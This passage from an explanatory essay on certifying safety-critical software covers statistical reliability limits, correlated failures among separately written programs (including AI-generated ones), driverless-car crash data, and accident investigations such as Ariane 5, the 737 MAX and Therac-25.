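British nuclear regulators expect two separate bodies of evidence for important safety software. The first, "production excellence", covers the quality of the development work, including the standards the developers followed, their quality assurance and their testing. The second comes from independent confidence-building measures, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished software, preferably with different methods, and assess the supplier's tests. If the development work has weaknesses, the applicant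 must compensate with further measures aimed at them.

At Sizewell B, a reactor that began operating in 1995, an independent team used MALPAS to analyse the roughly 100,000 lines of code in the main protection system. Engineers also compared the compiled program with its source code and ran a separate set of tests. The British approach requires a second examination of the whole product, whereas DO-178C requires independence for individual checks within one body of evidence. The second examination can reveal faults that the developer's process let through.

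Neither examination would reveal a wrong pressure limit in the requirements. At Darlington, people who understood reactor safety therefore had to review the requirements tables before a comparison of those tables with the code could count as evidence of safety.

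## What test hours and service records can show

Aviation regulators limit how often failure conditions may occur per flight hour, and neither a review nor a proof produces such a rate. The direct way to measure one is to run the system and count its failures, but the long running time required is a problem. The count includes failures caused by the requirements as well as those caused by the code, so it is evidence about both the design and the implementation.

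### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

Rushby explains the limit for catastrophic failure conditions with an imaginary fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic, which makes 100. If the fleet is to finish its life without a catastrophe, all 100 together should occur less than once in 10⁷ hours, and the share of each is a hundredth of that:

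(1 / 10⁷) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

European guidance derives the same figure from accident records. Airliners of the generation before software had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. That makes 10⁻⁷ accidents from system failures per flight hour, or 10⁻⁹ for each of 100 failure conditions.

Both derivations are rough. If all 100 failure conditions occurred at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of Rushby's fleet would be one, and the chance of having none would be 37 per cent. Manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flown in the same way would accumulate about 500 million hours, and the same limits would allow 50 catastrophes, but European guidance kept the 10⁻⁹ figure.

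### What failure-free testing supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it has to act. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough tests that a system as bad as p would pass them all only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be about 3/p

The same rule applies to hours of continuous running. The table assumes that each test demand takes ten minutes and that a single test rig runs day and night.

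| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

A thousand rigs would still need 342 years to complete the testing required in the last row, and a single failure during testing would raise the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Rushby put the practical limit of direct measurement for software at about 10⁻³.

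*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines reliability growth models, among other ways to estimate reliability. With these models, testers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second. But each remaining fault appears less often than the one before, and waiting for the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

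Testers can also run a system faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of about 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is almost no idle time to skip. Fast testing therefore helps with systems that seldom have to act, such as reactor protection, but hardly at all with systems in continuous control.

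Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free run should make a person believe. For somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that opinion. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe in those odds before the test starts.

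Littlewood and Strigini also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No realistic test would find a particular one of these faults, but a program with a thousand of them would fail about once every five years.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and accepted that, with much faster computers, engineers could now simulate very large numbers of tests cheaply. They expected reviewers to doubt the test equipment instead, especially the oracle, which is the program or person that decides whether each answer is right. After a million tests without a failure, a reviewer may wonder whether the oracle can recognise one. Rushby cites an analysis in which, under some starting beliefs, additional failure-free tests reduced confidence in the oracle instead of raising confidence in the system.

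They also pointed out that their paper had not set 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as the best anyone could ever demonstrate, though it was commonly read that way. What an applicant can show depends on the system and on how much testing the applicant can pay for. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that of a newer reactor design proposed for Britain needed 10⁻⁹.

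Some engineers used these results to defend DO-178B, arguing that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, a certifier may as well rely on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because good practice does not guarantee a particular failure rate. If the evidence leaves a certifier with limited confidence in a system, they thought it better for the certifier and the public to know it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

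### Whether the tests resemble service

This arithmetic holds only if testers draw their cases from the same mix of conditions the system will meet in service. Suppose engineers test the cargo-fire system against 3,000 simulated fires in a room-temperature laboratory, and it releases the gas every time. The formula gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than one fire in 1,000. But if one flight in ten has a hold too cold for the detectors, the system fails in about one fire in ten in service, a hundred times the limit the tests seemed to establish.

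More tests in the same laboratory would make the figure look better without reducing its error. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. To choose representative tests, engineers need to know which circumstances matter and how often each occurs, which they learn from hazard analysis. If the analysts overlooked cold holds, the testers will probably overlook them too.

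### Probability of imperfection

Rushby uses an idea from Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood to get from evidence of correctness to a failure rate. Software is perfect, in this sense, if it will never cause a safety failure, however long people use it. Perfection is judged against what the requirements should have been, rather than what they are, so the fire controller that faithfully applies the 2.5-volt threshold is correct but imperfect.

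Perfect software never fails, so all the risk comes from the possibility that the software is imperfect:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect)

The first term on the right, the probability of imperfection, is a degree of belief. Reviews and proofs can lower this term, and failure-free tests can lower the other. Rushby observes that the nuclear and aviation industries each use only half of the formula:

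| Case | P(imperfect) | P(failure given imperfect) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear practice | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ per demand |
| Nuclear, with some credit for good development | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ per demand |
| Aviation practice | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Rushby's estimate for Level A | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ per hour |

Nuclear regulators assume that the software has a fault and ask for extensive random testing. If they accepted that the chance of a fault was only one in ten, the applicant could reach the same result with 300 failure-free tests instead of 3,000. Aviation regulators assume that software with a fault will fail, so they rely entirely on evidence that the software is correct. For the service record of Level A software to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than one program in a billion could contain a dangerous fault.

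Rushby did not believe that DO-178B achieves this. Despite the crash-free record, he knew in 2011 of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. The programs concerned had flown far fewer than 10⁹ hours, so he guessed that recent software failed at a rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft heavily, though they take no credit for it under DO-178B. He thought it plausible that this testing keeps the second term below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴.

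This is a useful guess at the scale, but nobody has measured either input. In this simple form, the formula gives failures per demand, while the aviation figures are per hour, and Rushby admits to taking shortcuts. Oddly, the estimated share of imperfect programs also rises if whole-aircraft tests are better than he supposed. If imperfect software fails only once in 100,000 hours, one program in 100 would have to be imperfect to produce the same failure rate.

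The known incidents suggest that 10⁻⁴ may be too low an estimate of the probability that a program has a dangerous fault. At that rate, the industry would need to have certified tens of thousands of separate Level A programs to account for the several that misbehaved, and it has probably certified far fewer. Some of the programs in those incidents may have had lower assurance levels, which would weaken this argument.

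The formula also limits what proof can contribute. If a certifier puts the chance of a dangerous mistake in the requirements at one in 1,000, even a flawless proof of the code leaves the probability of imperfection at one in 1,000.

### Programs that fail together

Multiplying small probabilities can make modest evidence look strong. For example, three teams could each write the fire controller's program, and the system could act on the majority vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs.

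Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

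Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

Some mistakes were easy for several programmers to make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers.

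Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors share no habits, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1).

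Knight and Leveson drew a limited conclusion because they had studied one small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They accepted that voting might still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

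Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language or the AI company did not remove the overlap.

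Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of these had at least two members from the 27 programs with no failures, so the vote could not go wrong. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. A vote among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

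A certifier cannot establish that programs fail independently by running a longer experiment. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure. Someone who then assumed independence would estimate the joint failure rate at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low.

Rushby applies the same caution to combining different kinds of evidence. Reviewers and testers of the fire controller work from the same requirements, so both miss the faulty 2.5-volt threshold every time. If each group misses one fault in ten, the share missed by both could therefore be as high as one in ten, rather than the one in a hundred that multiplying gives. He wants certifiers to use Bayesian belief nets, which represent explicitly how one item of evidence depends on another.

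There is one arrangement in which multiplying is defensible. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which certainly has faults, and a backup B so simple that it might be perfect. Assume the worst about B, that if it has any fault, it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect:

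P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B imperfect)

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe this bound as conservative in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If the fire controller fails in one fire out of 1,000, and a simple backup circuit has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails in at most one fire out of 100,000. The certifier's doubts about the controller and the backup must also be separate. If both read the same detectors, a cold hold defeats both.

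### Driverless miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the arithmetic of failure-free testing to cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to cover 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. This target is far easier than aviation's. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

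Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost that far, though with paying passengers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's September 2026 figures, which cover 271 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) published a breakdown for the 220 million miles to the end of March. Waymo's data page lists 47 serious crashes avoided. The approximate crash counts below follow from those figures. The ranges allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

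| Severity | Miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 271 million | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79 to 84% |
| Serious injury or death | 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82 to 99% |
| Death | 271 million | 3, at the 2016 national rate | At least 1 | Unknown | |

There are enough miles to assess injuries in general. For serious injuries, the miles show a large reduction, but its size is uncertain because the count of three crashes could easily have been one or seven. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the September figure as 95 per cent, a change too small to be meaningful.

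Waymo's robotaxis have not driven enough miles to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the federal reports on Waymo for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death is included. With one death in 271 million miles, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. The cars may well be much safer than people in this respect too, but they would need to drive about 435 million miles with only that one death to show that they are no worse.

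An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, supports the general picture. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

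The results differed by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above in Austin, where the sample was small. A pooled average is therefore a weak basis for predicting how the cars would do in a new city. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The Institute could not repeat its comparison for Waymo's competitors because they do not have to publish their driverless mileage.

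### Staged approval in Utah

A regulator can also let a system into service gradually and treat the first users as part of the test. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI may choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

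If the physicians find no errors in 100 cases, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than 3 per cent. After those 100 cases, the review can no longer prevent errors, only detect them. If the physicians find no errors in 500 cases, the upper limit falls to 0.6 per cent, or three patients in 500. One error among the 500 would raise that limit to about 0.95 per cent.

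An AI that made a dangerous error with one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of getting through all 500 patients without making one. The pilot can therefore expose a system that is often wrong, but it provides little evidence about rare, serious errors. An error rate of 0.6 per cent might be acceptable if the harm is dry skin from a cream, but not if it is a severe allergic reaction. The short list of treatments probably contributes more to safety than the number of patients does, because it limits how bad an error can be.

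The limits also assume that physicians notice every error. If they notice half, 500 apparently faultless cases rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully.

### Rare contingencies and changed software

A service record covers only the circumstances that occurred. Suppose airlines have flown the cargo-fire system for 10 million hours without losing an aeroplane to fire. At the rate the FAA accepts for cargo fires, 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the average number of fires in that time would be 0.35, and there is a 70 per cent chance that there were none. If there were no fires, the system never had to put one out, and the record is evidence only that it seldom releases gas by mistake.

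The same applies on the road, where a situation that arises once in 500 million miles has a 58 per cent chance of not arising in 271 million. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data listed no Waymo incident in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so nobody could have found this weakness by counting crashes there.

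Software changes also make a service record harder to use as evidence. Waymo revised its software many times over the years in which it accumulated its miles, so no single version drove all of them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. On the strictest view, the count of failure-free hours returns to zero after every change, so a company that updates its software monthly would never accumulate much of a record.

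A more generous approach is to treat the developer's past updates as evidence about the next one. If n updates in a row were safe and the observer had no prior opinion, the probability that the next is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. After 20 safe updates that is 21/22, or about 95 per cent, which is far too low for a system that could kill people. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops a way to use the service records of earlier, similar systems to support a claim of perfection. However, there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993.

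If engineers can prove from the code that an update to the fire controller changes only the text of a cockpit message, the earlier service record still applies to the part that opens the valve. Without that proof, the certifier has to rely on noticing problems after the update. Suppose an update in a pilot programme like Utah's raised the error rate to 2 per cent, and physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week. There would be a 67 per cent chance that the first week's sample contained no errors.

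## What accident investigations show about which claim fails

A failure count combines design mistakes and coding mistakes. Accident investigators can often separate them by comparing what the program did with what its requirements specified. Rushby found that essentially all flight software failures began with faulty requirements and none with programming errors. The official reports on certified aircraft mostly support this finding, though some of the cases are harder to classify than he suggested. There are clear exceptions outside certified aircraft.

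### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software was practically the same as the older Ariane 4's. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a program in these units tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format too small to hold it.

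Engineers had looked for possible overflows and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster early in its flight. The project's partners had also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier was not required to test against it.

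The overflow led to the loss of the rocket because the specification told the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. That response makes sense if a random hardware fault caused the error and a healthy backup can take over. But the backup ran the same program on the same data and, as Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, had already shut down for the same reason. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which happened once, in 1989. The engineers kept it on Ariane 5 to avoid changing software that worked.

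The supplier followed its specification, so the design claim failed. In the notation of Gunter and colleagues, the program satisfied S, but W contained a statement about speed that was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5. No aviation authority certified Ariane 5, but reviewers from every major partner and some outside experts had examined it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought the volume of documents had obscured the assumption from outside reviewers. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed it. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations, but dropped the plan in 1992.

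A method meant for checking code might also have helped, because proving that the conversion never overflows requires an upper limit on horizontal speed. Somebody would have had to write that limit down, and an engineer who knew the new trajectory could then have seen that the limit was wrong.

### Sensor faults on a Boeing 777 and an Airbus A330

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its instruments indicated that it was flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

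The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the false readings to the unit that supplies motion data. The unit had six accelerometers and was designed to keep working when some of its parts failed. One accelerometer failed in June 2001, and the unit stopped using it. The rules allowed the aircraft to keep flying, and over the next four years a processor and a gyroscope in the same unit also failed. A second accelerometer then failed, about a second before the upset. Because the unit had been switched off and on since the first failure, its software began to use the first accelerometer's values again, which were falsely high.

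The manufacturer's records contained four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, so the restart procedure's assumption of at most one faulty accelerometer had been false before. None of those units had put out bad data. Accelerometers usually output zero when they fail, but this one had output a high value.

Whether this was a design or an implementation failure depends on which document counts as the specification. The unit's fault-detection software was supposed to ensure that only data from working sensors reached the aircraft, and the program broke that rule. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* says the anomaly had been in the software from the start. But the ATSB found that the detailed requirements used for testing did not include this combination of events, and the program passed every test based on them. Rushby's "none" relies partly on counting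 the program as correct because it met these detailed requirements, which were the ones the certifier's evidence addressed.

The FAA ordered airlines to replace the software, in an emergency directive that RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control* quotes.

The accident with serious injuries that Rushby counted, on a Qantas flight in October 2008, is easier to classify. An Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three motion-data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down in response to spikes in the data for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) records injuries to at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The computers were designed to ignore a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike present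 at the end of that period could get through. The designers had considered false values, but not spikes at that spacing. The program followed its algorithm correctly, so the design claim failed.

### The A340 fuel emergency

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying between Hong Kong and London ran short of usable fuel. One engine ran down and another began to lose power, according to the 2007 report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, although Rushby writes that both stopped. The crew opened valves by hand to reach fuel in other tanks and landed at Amsterdam.

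Two computers managed the fuel, and only the one that ranked as healthier sent commands to the pumps. Rushby explains that both had known faults but met the minimum standard for flight. The computer that ranked as healthier could not transmit, and the backup did not take over because it would do so only if both computers reported that they had failed.

The requirements were wrong because the rule for ranking the computers gave too little weight to the one ability that mattered. The same computers also generated the main low-fuel warning, so the crew did not get it. Certification rules at the time did not require a low-fuel warning independent of the fuel control system, so an applicant could have satisfied the certifier without one. The investigators recommended adding that requirement.

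### The 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS that moves the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

In its first version, MCAS activated only when speed, angle of attack and acceleration were all high, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the pilots moved the tail back and that sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

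Boeing's analysts classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major because they assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within a few seconds. The rule against single failures applies to catastrophic failure conditions, so it did not apply here. An accurate classification would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating a failed sensor. A failed sensor also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. On the flight from Jakarta, the first to crash, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the crew faced all of this while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

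In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, reported on the approval. It found that the documents Boeing submitted covered different pieces of MCAS but did not evaluate it as a complete and integrated function, and that Boeing had not adequately updated its assumptions as the design changed. A 2020 report by the US transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about MCAS's enlarged authority, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had done much of the approval work.

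MCAS followed its requirements on both flights, so the crashes fit Rushby's pattern, although he could no longer write that no passenger crash had been attributed to software. The same aircraft also had an implementation fault. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update. Nobody has shown that the alert would have saved either flight, but the software passed the checks without meeting its requirements.

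The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA approved the MAX-7, the smallest version of the aircraft, on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. Before approving it, the FAA required updates to the flight-control software and the crew alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). With the old anti-ice design, pilots who left the heating on in dry air could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. This was another design hazard, since it could occur without any part failing. The FAA also did or directly reviewed significant parts of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors.

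### Cases in which the code was wrong

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, describes two programming faults. If an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, one part of the program used the new settings while another kept the old ones. The other fault was a one-byte counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check. Earlier models had hardware that prevented such overdoses, but the manufacturer left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

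The manufacturer left software errors out of its fault tree, reasoning that testing had reduced them. American regulators allowed the machine onto the market because it was similar to earlier ones, and they did not examine its software. Both claims failed, because the design had no protection against programming errors and the program contained at least two such errors.

A clearer example comes from British air traffic control, where a flight data computer shut down in December 2014 and its backup, which ran identical software, did the same. Ashmore and colleagues put the disruption at up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. The official inquiry found that the program compared the number of active controller roles with a limit of 151 instead of the correct 193. The mistake dated from the 1990s but had no effect until a change the day before the shutdown raised the number of roles above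 151.

The same operator, NATS, had another shutdown in September 2026. Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026) reports that it led to 2,000 cancellations and that NATS traced it to a small section of code. A more urgent task interrupted an aircraft's request for an identification code, and NATS found that a difference of one millisecond would have avoided the problem. A timing fault like this is usually a programming error, although it could also result from requirements that didn't cover overlapping requests. An outage in 2023 was more like the Ariane 5 failure. A flight plan contained two different places with the same name, and both the main system and its backup stopped.

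NATS maintained that the 2026 failure had not compromised safety, because controllers could hand flights over manually at a lower rate. These cases are evidence that programming errors survive in large, carefully run systems, but they do not refute Rushby's statement, because authorities, as he noted, had traditionally certified ground software to different criteria from flight software.

Certified aircraft software has had at least one likely implementation error. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 left switched on for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, because a counter in each generator's control unit would overflow. That period matches a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.6 days. If all the units had started together, they would shut down together, even in flight. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory,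 and no aircraft lost power in this way. It is not public whether the programmers chose the size of the counter or a requirement specified it.

### The A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped its nose while cruising at 35,000 feet. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's factual report, as reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025).

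Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets were involved. European and American authorities ordered action on the same day. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register. About 550 of them might need a new or modified computer, which would take three hours' work per aircraft. According to the directive, the autopilot stayed on throughout the JetBlue incident, but the FAA judged that the fault could move the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose) hard enough to break the aircraft.

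High-energy particles can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains why a software update could make this more dangerous. Airliners mainly rely on several computers doing the same calculation, so that the others can outvote a corrupted one. Developers can also add protection in software, as Daniels and his colleagues did on the Airbus A380's landing gear by keeping three copies of every critical value. He suspects that the A320 update added a function that no other computer cross-checked and that had too little protection of its own. The remedy was mostly to return to the previous version of the software.

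The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Its factual report lists the software design of the elevator and aileron computer only as a possible contributing factor. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators at BEA, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching from one of these computers to another. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, experts disagree about whether radiation or the switch was the root cause. The two could be connected, since radiation might have corrupted a value and triggered the switch.

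It is therefore too early to say which claim failed in this incident. Flipped bits are a known contingency, and both authorities had published guidance on them. The design claim failed if the requirements for the new function omitted protection against flipped bits, and the implementation claim failed if the requirements included that protection but the program did not.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was designed to move the taxi out of traffic after a side impact.

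Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule if nobody is under the car. Cruise's design let the car move without confirming that, so the design claim failed, though a perception error led to the maneuver. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California, which had allowed Cruise to carry passengers without a driver, suspended its permits three weeks after the crash.

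Waymo's school-bus recall concerned a contingency that learner drivers are taught to handle. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo taxi driving around one, and the school district in Austin reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. At least five of the Austin cases came after Waymo had told the district about software changes. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

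School buses were a known contingency, and the required behaviour was clear. The built system did not reliably behave that way, so the implementation claim appears to have failed. However, much of the software learned its behaviour from data, so there may be no detailed design to check it against.

Also in January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact. Federal investigators asked whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at drop-off time. Showing that the car braked exactly as specified would not answer that question, because it concerns the design.

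### Studies that count where faults begin

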